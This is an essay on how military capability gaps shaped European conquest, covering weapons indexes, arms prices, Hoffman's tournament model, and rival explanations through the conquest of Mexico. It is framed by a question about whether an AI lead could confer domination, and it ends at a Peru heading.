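# Military capability gaps and domination in history, and what they imply for AI

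## How capability gaps and domination are measured

A military capability gap is a difference between two groups in their means of using force, including weapons, transport and the organisation of soldiers and supplies. Much of the evidence on what such gaps lead to comes from European expansion. By 1914 Europeans controlled, or had at some time conquered, about 84 percent of the world's land. The figure was already about 35 percent in 1800, when industrialisation had barely begun in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe. Scholars disagree on how far weapons explain this. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), by the economic historian Philip Hoffman, attributes it mainly to guns, armed ships and skill in using them. Other scholars put more weight on epidemics, local allies and quarrels among the peoples whom Europeans attacked. This history also bears on the newer question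 of whether a state or company with a large lead in artificial intelligence could dominate the rest.

Hoffman traced both percentages to an older book by the historian David Fieldhouse, who named no source for them. He then recalculated them and got 83.0 to 84.4 percent for 1914 and 36 to 51 percent for 1800. The 1800 range depends on how much of the land that Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they really held, and he kept the lower published number. The count includes Europe itself (8 percent of the world's land), the Russian Empire and former colonies such as the United States. Counting only colonial empires gives half the 1914 share. *Civilized Barbarism* (2023), by the political scientist Paul MacDonald, cites an estimate that these empires held 42 percent of the planet's area and 32 percent of its people at their height before the Second World War.

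The pace of colonisation also differed between continents. A table from 1906, which the Indian ocean-data centre INCOIS reproduces in *Colonial expansion 1876–1900*, puts the colonised share of Africa at 10.8 percent in 1876 and 90.4 percent in 1900. The share of Asia rose only from 51.5 to 56.6 percent. Peter Turchin, in a review that shares the title of Hoffman's book, notes that China and the Ottoman Empire, though uncolonised, were not truly independent either.

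### Conquest, atrocity and extraction

"Domination" covers three outcomes that people often conflate: conquest, extraction and atrocity. Conquest means taking lasting political control of another group's territory. Extraction means taking labour, goods, land or people by force or threat. Researchers mostly measure atrocity by civilian victimisation or mass killing, and MacDonald uses both measures. Civilian victimisation is a wartime strategy that targets and kills, or tries to kill, noncombatants. Mass killing is the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years.

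A capability gap can predict one of these outcomes but not another. When the Portuguese reached the Indian Ocean around 1500, their armed ships could bombard cities and defeat larger fleets. According to Hoffman, they used this advantage to force their way into the spice trade and sell "protection" to Asian merchants, but held little land beyond a string of forts. The gap would therefore seem hardly to matter if measured by territory, but to matter a great deal if measured by money taken. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Western Imperialism, 1880–1914* raises a similar difficulty when it describes nineteenth-century China and Japan as "opened" by Western pressure but politically independent. Atrocity need not follow the other two outcomes. A ruler who surrenders at once to a far stronger army may lose the whole country with few deaths, while two well-matched armies can starve each other's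 cities for years.

### Weapons from the matchlock to the machine gun

Around 1600 a European musketeer carried a matchlock, which he fired by bringing a lighted cord to the powder. About half the shots misfired, and pikemen had to protect him from cavalry while he reloaded. In the late seventeenth century the flintlock replaced the matchlock and lit the powder with a spark from a flint. The bayonet, a blade fixed to the end of the musket, let musketeers defend themselves against cavalry without pikemen, and pikes disappeared by the early eighteenth century. In the 1830s European armies adopted the percussion lock, which set off the charge with a small explosive cap and misfired far less often. The Minié rifle of 1849 fired a bullet that expanded to grip the grooves inside the barrel, which gave ordinary soldiers a rifle's range and accuracy without its slow loading. Prussia issued the first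 practical breech-loading rifle to its troops in 1848. It loaded from the rear, fired three to five times as fast as a muzzle-loader and allowed a soldier to reload lying down. Repeating rifles, which fire several shots between reloadings, followed in 1860, and an improved version with a detachable box magazine appeared in 1879. The earliest machine guns, such as the Gatling of the early 1860s, had to be cranked by hand. Hiram Maxim's machine gun of 1884 was automatic, fired three to four times as fast and reached European armies around 1890. Field guns light enough to move about a battlefield date back to the French invasion of Italy in 1494. Gunmakers added rifled barrels in the late 1850s, steel tubes in 1864 and, in 1897, a mechanism that absorbed the recoil so that the crew didn't have to aim again after every shot.

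### Four ways to measure a gap

Most of those dates come from Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender (2025), in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816–2023*, which offers the most direct measure of a gap: a list of the weapons each side had. The two Copenhagen researchers went through about 500 sources to establish when each state adopted each of 29 weapon types. The types fall into seven categories: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones. From the list they build an arms technology index, which for state *i* in year *t* is

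I(i,t) = Σⱼ d(i,j,t)

where d equals 1 if the state uses weapon type *j*, or uses something more advanced in the same category, and 0 otherwise. Take an imaginary state in 1895 with box-magazine rifles, automatic machine guns and breech-loading artillery. It scores 6 for small arms, because the box-magazine rifle is the sixth step on that ladder, plus 2 for machine guns and 4 for artillery, which makes 12. A neighbour with percussion muskets and smoothbore field guns scores 2 plus 1, or 3.

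The difference of nine gives only a ranking, because a percussion lock and a stealth fighter each add one point. The ranking is right only if states adopt weapons in roughly the same order, an assumption Hariri and Wingender call a useful first approximation. The index also ignores quantities, so a state with ten machine guns scores the same as a state with ten thousand. Hariri and Wingender defend this by arguing that armies standardise quickly once they adopt a weapon. They cite Russia, which chose the Mosin-Nagant rifle in 1891 and within five years had made two million, enough for every soldier. Their defence seems fair for Russia but less fair for a ruler who bought a few guns from a foreign dealer.

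The index's omissions matter more for colonial history. It leaves out navies because landlocked countries do not need them, nuclear weapons because it covers only conventional arms, and ballistic missiles because governments seldom use them at home (Hariri and Wingender first collected the data to study internal repression). It also leaves out training, doctrine and supply, since it counts only equipment made to kill. It covers only recognised members of the international state system from 1816 onward, so it excludes the Portuguese advantage in the Indian Ocean and the arms of most peoples whom Europeans colonised in Africa and the Pacific. Hariri and Wingender have used the index to study questions that suit it better, such as who won wars between states and how autocrats survived protest. To study how fast weapons spread, they use the adoption dates of individual weapon types instead of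 the index.

Prices reach further back. In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2011), Hoffman reasons that if muskets get cheaper while wages, iron and wood do not, gunmakers must have learned to get more musket out of the same inputs. He estimates

ln(p/w₀) = a − bt + Σ sᵢ ln(wᵢ/w₀) + u

where p is the price of the weapon, w₀ the skilled wage, wᵢ the prices of the other inputs, sᵢ their shares in cost, t the year and u an error term. The number of interest is b, the yearly growth in productivity. The method assumes competition among gunmakers, so that price follows cost. For English artillery between 1382 and 1439, b comes out at 1.4 percent a year, and for French artillery between 1463 and 1785 at 0.6 percent, in economies where long-run growth above 0.1 percent was unusual. French muskets managed only 0.1 percent, but that figure takes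 no account of the flintlock being a better weapon than the matchlock.

Hoffman uses a physical measure of improvement in the use of guns: the number of successful shots a French infantryman fired per minute, averaged over men with and without guns. In the early seventeenth century, only 40 percent had a gun. They could attempt one shot a minute with a matchlock, and half of the attempts failed, so the average was 0.2. By 1750, every man had a flintlock and could attempt three shots a minute, of which a third failed, so the average was 2.0, ten times higher.

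All this is good evidence that European arms improved, but much weaker evidence of a gap with Asia, because nobody has comparable price series for Asia. Hoffman has two Chinese musket prices, from 1619 and 1630. By these prices, muskets were three to nine times as expensive relative to food in China as in France or England. He considers this too little evidence for firm conclusions and suspects that one price is for a special weapon. He relies more on the direction of trade, since guns and gunnery experts went from Europe to Asia and hardly ever the other way. The prices also leave out ships, where he thinks Europe's lead was probably greatest.

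A third approach counts the resources a state could turn into weapons, rather than the weapons themselves. Correlates of War, an academic project that compiles data on states and wars since 1816, publishes the standard version in its *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*. The index combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. For each component, the project calculates a state's share of that year's total for all states, then averages the six shares to get the state's score. The project warns that the quality of the figures varies greatly between states and years.

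A deeper problem is that measures of size can overstate strength. Michael Beckley (2018) points out in *The Power of Nations* that China had the world's largest economy and military until the 1890s, yet it fought at least a dozen wars on its own soil in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and lost every one. Ashley Tellis and colleagues (2000), writing for the research organisation RAND, note that some aggregate indicators ranked Iraq and the Soviet Union as significant powers shortly before Iraq's army proved ineffectual in war and the Soviet state collapsed from within. Hariri and Wingender find that their own index correlates only moderately with material resources, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

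Battle losses come closest to measuring how a capability gap affects combat. The usual statistic is the loss-exchange ratio, the number of enemy casualties an army inflicts for each one it suffers. This is easy to calculate for a war between two states, but in a coalition war total casualties do not show who inflicted them. The *Loss Exchange Ratio Database Project* (Kathryn Cochran and Stephen Long, 2017) therefore assigned losses to pairs of opponents for every war with more than two combatants between 1816 and 1990. A favourable ratio may reflect factors such as training rather than better equipment. *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long, 2004) attributes much of the apparent battlefield advantage of democracies to better-educated people and smoother relations between soldiers and civilian leaders.

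### Which wars get counted

Any test of these measures also needs a list of wars, and Correlates of War keeps three. Interstate wars are between recognised states, and civil wars are within a state. "Extra-state" wars, which include colonial wars, are between a state and a people outside its borders whom it does not recognise as a state. The category depends on recognition, whatever the scale of the fighting. MacDonald's examples of colonial wars include the Opium War of 1839, in which Britain fought the organised army of the Chinese Empire.

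Splitting the wars into separate lists contributed to the neglect of colonial wars. Researchers have published hundreds of studies using the interstate list and hardly any using the extra-state one, although colonial wars were more common. MacDonald, who assembled 193 cases of a state taking part in a colonial war between 1816 and 2003, counts an average of 9.3 new colonial wars per decade against 5.0 interstate wars. He also attributes the neglect to poor records. Colonial officials hid or renamed what their troops did, so that a massacre became a "battle" in the reports sent home, and scholars rarely collected the testimony of the colonised. MacDonald chose to limit his own list to European states and other great powers fighting outside Europe, which excludes China's subjugation of Tibet.

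Even a complete list of wars would mislead, because wars happen only where both sides choose to fight. Statisticians call this bias a selection effect. Suppose an empire with machine guns confronts 100 small kingdoms that have none. Sixty judge resistance hopeless and accept a governor. Forty fight, perhaps because they have mountains to retreat to, and the empire defeats 20 of them. A second empire confronts 100 kingdoms as well armed as it is. None submits, and the empire chooses to fight 40 and defeats 16. A list of wars leaves out the 60 kingdoms that submitted, so it shows the first empire winning 50 percent of its wars and the second 40 percent, and machine guns seem to add ten percentage points. When all the kingdoms are counted, 80 of the 100 that faced machine guns lost their independence, compared with 16 of the 100 that faced an evenly armed empire.

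The numbers are invented, but there are real cases like the sixty kingdoms. Hoffman notes that Europeans took some of their territory without fighting, though the threat of force always backed their claims. Datasets of wars can leave out these conquests and also those that met brief resistance, because a conflict must cause enough deaths to count as a war. Early Correlates of War research by J. David Singer counted only international wars with more than 1,000 battle-connected deaths, and MacDonald likewise requires 1,000 deaths on both sides combined.

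Selection can also make weapons look more decisive than they were. In the 103 interstate wars that Hariri and Wingender examine, the state that started the war won 70 percent of the time, counting a draw as half a win, which they attribute to states tending to attack when they expect to win. Attackers will favour victims that are poor, divided or without allies as well as badly armed, and would have beaten some of them without better weapons. Researchers can include kingdoms that submitted without a war by starting with a list of places and checking which lost their independence, but they still have to separate the effect of weapons from everything else that made a place an attractive target.

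## The case that better weapons made conquest possible

The best-known argument that weapons explain European conquest is the military revolution thesis, which the historian Geoffrey Parker did most to develop. Between about 1500 and 1800, gunpowder changed how Europeans fought on land and at sea. Shipwrights armed ships with cannon, and engineers designed fortresses that could withstand bombardment. Infantry learned volley fire, in which the front row of musketeers shoots, then reloads while the rows behind take its place. Armies that fought this way needed more drill, supplies and money, and rulers built administrations to provide them. The military historian Tonio Andrade summarises the thesis in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2016), a critical essay on models of this kind. In his summary, Europeans expanded before 1800 because of all these advantages together, which they developed through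 an unusually long run of wars with one another.

Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981) makes a similar argument about the nineteenth century, adding steamships and quinine, a drug against malaria, to guns. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, the biologist Jared Diamond looks much further back. Eurasia had more plants and animals that were easy to domesticate, and fewer barriers to the spread of crops and techniques. Its peoples therefore farmed and built cities earlier, and had been exposed for longer to the diseases that come from livestock and crowding. This may explain why Eurasians conquered the Americas and not the reverse. But as Hoffman points out, the Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans and South Asians had the same head start, so that head start can't explain why the conquerors came from western Europe.

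The usual explanation for Europe's lead in weapons is competition. The historian Paul Kennedy argued that rivalry between European states drove an arms race, while competitive markets encouraged invention and kept any one state from taking over the continent. Hoffman thinks this explanation is incomplete. European farmers also sold in highly competitive markets, yet their productivity hardly grew. Eighteenth-century India had markets and incessant war, and its armies quickly adopted the latest weapons, but most of the new weapons came from the West. So he set out to explain when rivalry improves weapons and when it doesn't.

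### The tournament model

In economics, a tournament is a contest in which the winner takes a prize and the losers get nothing. In early modern Europe the contestants were kings and princes, and the prize was glory, territory, a trading advantage or victory over enemies of the faith. They had trained for war since childhood. The future Philip IV of Spain besieged a toy fortress with a model army at seven, and the future Louis XIII of France was firing real muskets at eight. Rulers won glory from wars that their subjects paid for in taxes, and risked little themselves. By Hoffman's count, no sovereign of a major western European power lost the throne after defeat in a foreign war between 1498 and 1789. Rulers also could not easily negotiate a settlement instead of fighting, because glory cannot be divided or won without a battle.

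Turchin, in his review of Hoffman, doubts that European rulers loved glory more than Genghis Khan or Toyotomi Hideyoshi did. He also thinks the premise is unnecessary, since intense war eliminates societies that do not glorify it. In Europe, the number of independent states fell from more than 500 in 1450 to about 30 in 1914. The objection does little to weaken Hoffman's model, because Hoffman says that these motives existed elsewhere in Eurasia and so cannot account for Europe's lead. He uses them to explain why rulers fought at all, and explains the difference between regions by what war cost their rulers.

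Suppose two rulers are deciding whether to fight over a prize worth P. A ruler who wants a chance at it must first pay a fixed cost b, the price of setting up an army or navy and a tax system. He then spends an amount of money z on the war. What matters to him is the political trouble of raising that money, from resentful taxpayers to nobles who expect exemptions, and c stands for this trouble per unit of money. His chance of winning equals his share of what the two rulers spend together. Ruler 1 therefore expects to gain

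P·z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

and ruler 2 expects the same with the subscripts exchanged. Each goes on spending until one more unit of money adds as much to his expected prize as it costs him. Setting the derivative of each ruler's gain to zero gives

P·z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁ and P·z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂

Adding the two equations and rearranging them gives total spending:

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

Dividing one by the other shows that z₁/z₂ = c₂/c₁, so the ruler who raises money more cheaply spends more. Call him ruler 1. His rival wins with probability c₁/(c₁ + c₂), and putting this back into the rival's expected gain leaves P·[c₁/(c₁ + c₂)]² − b. The rival will fight only if that is not negative, which means

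P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

If the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and both rulers have a unit cost of 1, they go to war, because the prize exceeds the minimum of 40 needed for both to fight. Each spends 25 on the fighting and expects to gain 50 − 25 − 10 = 15. If the second ruler's unit cost is 3 instead, the prize would have to be worth 160 to draw him in. Fighting for a prize of 100 would give him a one in four chance of winning, worth 25 on average, and he would pay 18.75 for the fighting and 10 for the army, an expected loss of 3.75. He therefore stays at home, and the stronger ruler takes the prize without a war.

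A third case matters for the comparison with Asia. If both rulers have a unit cost of 2, they still go to war, because only the ratio of their costs affects that decision. But together they spend 25 instead of 50. Two regions can therefore go to war equally often even if one spends half as much on it.

In Hoffman's account, spending on war mattered because Europeans before 1800 improved their weapons and tactics mainly through learning by doing, which meant fighting with them and correcting their mistakes. Each unit of money spent on war buys another chance of finding an improvement, such as a lighter gun carriage or a faster drill. If that chance is 1 percent per unit, a war on which the rulers spend 50 units has about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one improvement, and a war on which they spend 25 has about a 22 percent chance. If one ruler stays out, there is no war to learn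 from. After each war the losers copy the winner, and the next round starts from a higher level. The room for improvement depends on the technology. Gunpowder weapons were new and had a great deal of it, whereas swords and mounted archery had little.

### Europe and Asia compared

Jari Eloranta's review of Hoffman lists four conditions for sustained innovation that follow from this. Rulers must fight often, spend heavily and steadily on war, use gunpowder weapons, and face few obstacles to adopting improvements. Frequent war requires a valuable prize and rivals with similar costs. Heavy spending also requires those costs to be low.

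Western Europe met all four conditions. The main European powers were at war 71 percent of the time between 1550 and 1600, and 43 percent of the time between 1700 and 1750. In the 1780s France spent more than 7 percent of its national product on the military and Britain 12 percent, counting payments on war debts. The United States spent about 5 percent at the end of the Cold War. Versailles cost less than 2 percent of Louis XIV's tax revenue, according to Hoffman. Innovations also spread fast. In *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, a Caltech interview about the book, he explains that rulers can imitate one another's ships and guns only if their countries are small and close together.

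Eloranta thinks Hoffman gives too little weight to how states paid for war. The Dutch and later the British borrowed cheaply from their own merchants, which gave them a large advantage by the end of the eighteenth century. He also thinks raw materials mattered more to who won than Hoffman's model allows. Cheap credit fits easily into the model as a lower c. But then Europe's lead in weapons depended partly on its financial markets, which makes it harder to treat weapons as the cause of conquest and money as background.

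In Hoffman's account, China usually lacked several of the conditions. A strong dynasty had already beaten its rivals, as in the example where the weaker ruler stays out. The Jesuit Matteo Ricci, after nearly three decades in the country, wrote that its rulers could easily conquer their neighbours but had no interest in doing so. Taxes were also low. Even if China had spent all its tax revenue on its military, and France and Britain only half of theirs, France would have spent 2.4 times as much per person as China, and Britain 3.2 times as much, measured in days of a labourer's wages. China's main enemies were mounted nomads from the northern steppe, and Hoffman considers early guns of little use against them.

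Japanese armies may have used volley fire as early as the 1570s, before Europeans did in the 1590s. But the Tokugawa shoguns then defeated all their rivals, and the military competition ended. India resembles the case in which both rulers find it hard to raise money. Its states fought constantly, but Hoffman argues that raising taxes and centralising finances was politically too difficult for them to spend as much as European rulers did on improving weapons. Much Indian warfare also relied on fast-moving cavalry. The Ottomans fought so often that the figures above count them among the European powers, and they made good artillery in the early sixteenth century. But according to Hoffman, political and economic obstacles kept their rulers from mobilising resources on the European scale.

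Hoffman traces these differences back to political history. China had a powerful empire early, while western Europe had no strong state for centuries after the fall of Rome. He thinks none of this was inevitable. He suggests that if Charlemagne's heirs had not fallen out and the Mongols had not subjugated China, historians might now be asking why China conquered the world.

Andrade disputes much of Hoffman's account of China. Imperial armies used guns against mounted nomads with considerable success from the fourteenth century to the eighteenth, and officials designed shorter, faster-firing guns for this. In the south, Chinese armies mostly fought enemies on foot. The general Qi Jiguang described volley fire in 1560, decades before it appeared in the Netherlands. China's size doesn't seem to have slowed the spread of weapons either. After Chinese forces captured Portuguese guns in 1522, officials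 sent them 1,500 miles north, and Beijing was producing similar ones by the following year. China was also less peaceful and united than Hoffman's model requires. He generally leaves out wars against rebels and pirates, some of which were enormous.

These details support a different chronology. In *An Accelerating Divergence?* (2011), Andrade argued that China had its own military revolution in the 1300s. In his 2016 essay he judges Chinese gunpowder technology equal to Europe's or better until the late 1600s, apart from a lag between about 1470 and 1520. He thinks China fell badly behind only in the eighteenth century, especially between 1760 and 1839, when the Qing dynasty had few wars. Hoffman puts the lag in the late seventeenth century "if not before", though he accepts from Andrade's work that European infantry drill was no better than Chinese drill in 1700. Their dates for land warfare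 therefore differ by a few decades.

Andrade and Hoffman differ more over the cause of Europe's lead. Andrade argues that innovation was rapid in wartime and stagnated in peacetime, which agrees with the core of Hoffman's tournament model. But this pattern counts against Hoffman's extra claims that nomads, distance and cost explain why war improved weapons less in Asia. India is the more important test, because it is Hoffman's main example of constant war without innovation. Andrade believes that South Asian armies did innovate rapidly in the eighteenth century, though he gives few details. If he is right, the simpler theory that war improves weapons may be enough, and Europe would have led mainly because its wars rarely stopped.

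### What arms prices show

If Europeans learned by fighting, their weapons should have become cheaper to make. Hoffman collected prices from sources including the Nantes town archives, a French naval foundry's accounts and published collections of English and French prices. He seldom found the price of a gun and the prices of labour, iron and wood for the same year, so he calculated his growth rates for English and French artillery using long-run average input prices. He also assumed each input's share of the cost, with half going to skilled labour. Other plausible shares changed the results by no more than 0.1 percentage points a year.

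As a check, he compared weapons with civilian goods made from similar materials. For England he chose spades, which like handguns consist of wood and metal and whose manufacture probably changed little before the eighteenth century. For France he had to make do with lathing nails, the small nails that hold strips of wood under plaster. The equation is

ln(p/q) = k − dt + Σ eᵢ ln(wᵢ/w₀) + u

where p is the price of the weapon, q the price of the spade or nail, k a constant, t the year, w₀ the skilled wage, wᵢ the prices of other inputs, eᵢ the differences in their cost shares between the two goods, and u an error term. The number d is the yearly growth in productivity of weapon-making beyond that of spade-making or nail-making.

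| Product | Compared with | Period | Extra productivity growth per year | Number of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English artillery | Spades | 1382–1439 | 2.4% | 10 |
| English muskets | Spades | 1620–1678 | 1.6% | 7 |
| English pistols | Spades | 1556–1706 | 1.1% | 12 |
| English gunpowder | Spades | 1515–1791 | 0.8% | 62 |
| French artillery | Lathing nails | 1463–1785 | 0.7% | 25 |
| French muskets | Lathing nails | 1475–1792 | 0.4% | 37 |
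| French gunpowder | Lathing nails | 1359–1765 | 0.3% | 68 |

If productivity grew by 1.1 percent a year and input prices stayed constant, the price of an English pistol relative to a spade would fall by about four-fifths in 150 years. Even in English farming, one of the more successful parts of the pre-industrial economy, productivity grew by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year. The fastest growth in gunmaking came at the beginning, between 1399 and 1431, when gunmakers in Frankfurt learned to cast small handguns with much less copper. Their productivity rose by 3 percent a year, faster than productivity in British cotton textiles during the Industrial Revolution.

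Some of the individual estimates are weak. Three of the English ones are based on a dozen prices or fewer, and the French musket figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gunpowder may have become cheaper because saltpetre, its main ingredient, did. Hoffman calculates that if typical growth were 0.4 percent a year, there would be only a 6 percent chance of seven results this high. But that calculation treats the seven as independent, and they share two benchmarks, so an error in the spade prices would distort all four English figures.

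A price can also fall because a monopoly breaks up. Charles I gave the English handgun makers a monopoly in 1631, during the period that the musket and pistol prices cover. Hoffman replies that the monopoly did not work at first, because buyers could import guns and any village blacksmith could make a matchlock. If it worked better after the government restricted imports in 1661–62, it would have raised later prices and hidden some of the productivity growth. The estimated growth rates are also too low because they ignore improvements in the guns themselves. No single rate deserves much trust, but all seven show productivity growth.

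The comparison with China is much less reliable. Both Chinese musket prices come from Xu Guangqi, an official and Christian convert who wanted the Ming army to adopt Western weapons. Andrade adds that they are wartime prices from the north, when guns were scarce, and that the southern provinces of Fujian and Guangdong, known for their metalwork, may well have made guns more cheaply.

Much of the gap also comes from the price of food. In silver, Hoffman's Chinese musket of 1619 cost about twice as much as an English one of 1620–21. Dividing by the price of calories raises the ratio to five and a half, because English flour cost nearly three times as much per calorie as Chinese rice. Using unmilled wheat, which was cheaper than flour, lowers it to about three and a half. Such relative prices are the right guide to which region would specialise in making guns, but a poor guide to how well armed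 its soldiers were.

Hoffman's better evidence comes from what people did with the weapons. After the naval battle of Lepanto, Venetian founders judged the captured Ottoman cannon fit only for melting down, and even then they had to add fresh metal. They rejected these guns at a time when soldiers salvaged even the clothes of dead comrades. In seventeenth-century China, emperors had Jesuit missionaries help them produce artillery. The Chinese craftsmen who cast the guns were at least as skilled as the best European founders, but the Jesuits had books on how to design and test cannon. The tournament model predicts that European wars would produce this kind of knowledge. The size of Europe's lead is still disputed. The historian Gábor Ágoston considers its technological advantage over the Ottomans minimal until the late seventeenth century, although he agrees that the experts for hire were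 European.

### From better weapons to conquest

One can accept all this and still doubt that the lead in weapons decided particular conquests. Hoffman says in his article on prices that productivity in making guns cannot account for the conquests by itself. Tactics, training, supply and war finance mattered too, and so did the luck of facing divided opponents. His book includes most of these factors by defining "gunpowder technology" more broadly, to cover swords and pikes as well as guns, ships and forts, along with the methods of drilling, supplying and commanding the men who used them. Andrade is therefore mistaken to say that Hoffman means only firearms and artillery.

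However, Hoffman's wide definition of technology includes everything that made victory more likely, so the victors had the better technology almost by definition. A real test would have to measure each side's technology without looking at who won. The prices do that, but only for guns and gunpowder.

Geography weakens the link further. Andrade points out that most of the 35 percent of the world's land that Europeans controlled by 1800 was in the Americas. Outside Europe and the Americas, the only significant areas they held were Siberia and parts of South and Southeast Asia. Native American armies had no guns when Europeans first arrived. An Ottoman or Ming force would also have had firearms that these armies lacked, so it made no difference in those battles whether muskets were cheaper in London than in Beijing.

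Europe's lead over Asia might still explain why it was Europeans who arrived. In the abstract of *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman stresses that gunpowder weapons had great advantages for fighting at a distance and conquering faraway places. A small crew with cannon and a fort supplied by sea could hold out against far larger numbers. In his book, he adds that Europe's political history put these weapons into the hands of private adventurers, who could use them abroad for profit. This seems a more promising explanation than cheap muskets, but it depends on ships and on who was free to send them, and the price data cover neither.

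Hoffman also acknowledges European failures. The Spanish and Portuguese could not conquer the kingdom of Ndongo in Angola, and tropical disease kept most Europeans out of Africa until the nineteenth century. Nomads on the North American plains adopted parts of the European technology and used them to fight a successful guerrilla war for generations.

Hoffman's boldest reply is to historians who credit local allies for conquests in Mexico or the Indian Ocean. He argues that those allies chose to join a handful of foreigners because the foreigners' weapons made victory possible, so the allies' numbers are evidence of the technology's power. This is plausible, but the allies could have had other reasons. A ruler with a hated neighbour might welcome any extra force, and might prefer a small foreign one because it looked easy to control after the war.

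## The case that disease, allies and local politics mattered more before 1800

A central question for the main rival to the military revolution thesis is why local rulers sided with Europeans. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over other civilisations from the late fifteenth century to the late eighteenth. He attributes their expansion in those years to disease in the Americas, their deference towards strong Asian and African states, and a supremacy at sea that they gained largely because other powers did not contest it. In his view, Europeans dominated the world only after the Industrial Revolution, and only briefly.

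### Expansion without large armies

Sharman finds almost nothing overseas like the large, drilled, state-funded armies of the military revolution. In passages reproduced in Philobiblon's *Notes from Empires of the Weak*, he writes that European forces abroad usually numbered in the hundreds and fought differently from armies in Europe in nearly every respect. Musketeers firing massed volleys while protected by pikemen hardly ever appeared overseas. Many expeditions were also private ventures. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, belonged to shareholders, though its charter let it build forts, appoint commanders and make treaties. Its governor Jan Pieterszoon Coen told the directors in 1614 that "we cannot carry on trade without war nor war without trade". Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* concludes that innovations missing from the expeditions cannot explain what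 the expeditions achieved.

According to Kinkel (2019), in a review of *Empires of the Weak*, European states lost more often than they won when they sent large professional armies against the Ottomans in North Africa and eastern Europe. Portugal also lost a major battle in Morocco, which the Ottomans never ruled, in 1578, and the Portuguese king died in it. *Spain and the Military Revolution* describes Spain's fortresses on the North African coast as almost entirely dependent on supplies from Spain, and Ceuta was under siege from 1694 to 1720. As late as 1739, Austria had to hand Belgrade back to the Ottomans after an unsuccessful war (*Western Warfare in its Global Context, 1775–1815*).

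These defeats are weaker evidence against the weapons theory than they seem, because the capability gap with the Ottomans was small and the theory predicts hard fighting when the gap is small. But they do rule out the stronger claim that drill, fortresses and state finance gave Europeans an edge over everyone else by 1600.

Sharman concedes that Europeans had a tactical advantage at sea, which his paper *Gunboat Diplomacy* attributes to their ships. These carried cannon that could hole an enemy at the waterline, their hulls withstood the lighter guns of Asian ships, and their rigging let them sail closer to the wind and so choose when to fight. But he thinks Europeans won control of the eastern seas mainly because the great Asian states did not compete for it. Ming China sent expeditions of up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433. Japan moved more than 100,000 soldiers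 to Korea in the 1590s, which no European power could have matched overseas until the nineteenth century. However, these states' rulers cared more about land. One Gujarati ruler dismissed wars at sea as "merchants' affairs", and the Mughals, who ruled most of India, found it cheaper to buy Europeans off than to build a navy.

Several states contested European power at sea, so "by default" describes China and the Mughals better than it describes everyone else. The Mamluks of Egypt sent a fleet against the Portuguese and lost to them at Diu, in western India, in 1509. The Ottomans mounted the largest Indian Ocean expedition of the century in 1538 and failed to dislodge the Portuguese. Chinese junks beat a Portuguese squadron in 1522, but European ships usually won in open water.

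On land, Europeans mostly needed local rulers' permission. African rulers called themselves lords of the land and the Europeans "masters of water". When the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, Mughal forces besieged Bombay, and by 1690 the Company had to beg for pardon and pay a fine before it could trade again. Japan would have been no easier to defeat. According to HistoryNet, only the greatest European generals, with their whole armies, would have stood a chance in the Japanese battles of 1575 and 1600.

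Hoffman can accept most of this, because his theory concerns what small forces could do with ships, forts and disciplined men. He and Sharman disagree about why particular conquests succeeded. If Sharman is right, well-armed Europeans should have failed where they had neither allies nor an epidemic, and their allies should have joined for their own reasons. If Hoffman is right, the allies should have joined because European weapons made victory possible, and without those weapons the same quarrels and epidemics should not have brought down an empire.

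Hoffman's objection to Diamond also applies to disease, since other Eurasians shared the Europeans' resistance to smallpox and measles. Disease explains even less in Asia, where the people Europeans colonised were equally resistant, as Hoffman says in the Caltech interview.

### Mexico

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* treats Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico as a precedent for AI. Cortés landed there in 1519 with several hundred men. The Aztec emperor Moctezuma controlled most of central Mexico, but not Tlaxcala, an independent state between the coast and his island capital of Tenochtitlan. The Tlaxcalans became Cortés's most important allies. Cortés entered the capital in November, took Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him, until a Spanish massacre of nobles set off a revolt. According to the Macmillan textbook, the Spaniards fought their way out of the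 city on 30 June 1520 and retreated about a hundred miles to Tlaxcala.

Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan at the end of that year and killed Moctezuma's successor, so an inexperienced ruler faced Cortés when he returned in 1521. Cortés now had, by Hoffman's figures, 904 Europeans and some 75,000 Native American allies, or about 83 for every European, but the siege still took three months.

Hoffman accepts that Cortés's allies were crucial but argues that they could not have taken Tenochtitlan by themselves. The city stood in a lake, and its defenders could remove the bridges in the causeways and shoot at attackers from canoes. Cortés's men built thirteen brigantines (small armed galleys) about fifty miles away, and his allies carried them to the lake in pieces. The brigantines defeated the canoes, protected the men on the causeways and cut off the city's food. The allies cut gaps in the causeways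 to let the brigantines through. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, although he could then replace the allies' dead leaders with men loyal to him. Enough Aztec warriors survived the disease to make the siege long and bitter.

The conduct of the Tlaxcalans partly supports each side. They had stayed independent of the Aztecs before 1519 but had not taken Tenochtitlan, so the Spaniards probably added something essential. But Hoffman says that Europeans attracted allies by looking like winners, and the Tlaxcalans took Cortés in in July 1520 even though he had just lost the city, his first brigantines and a large part of his army. Hatred of the Aztecs seems to have mattered more to them at that point than faith in Spanish arms. If Cortés needed both the brigantines and the 75,000 men to win, there is no sensible way to say which contributed more.

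### Peru

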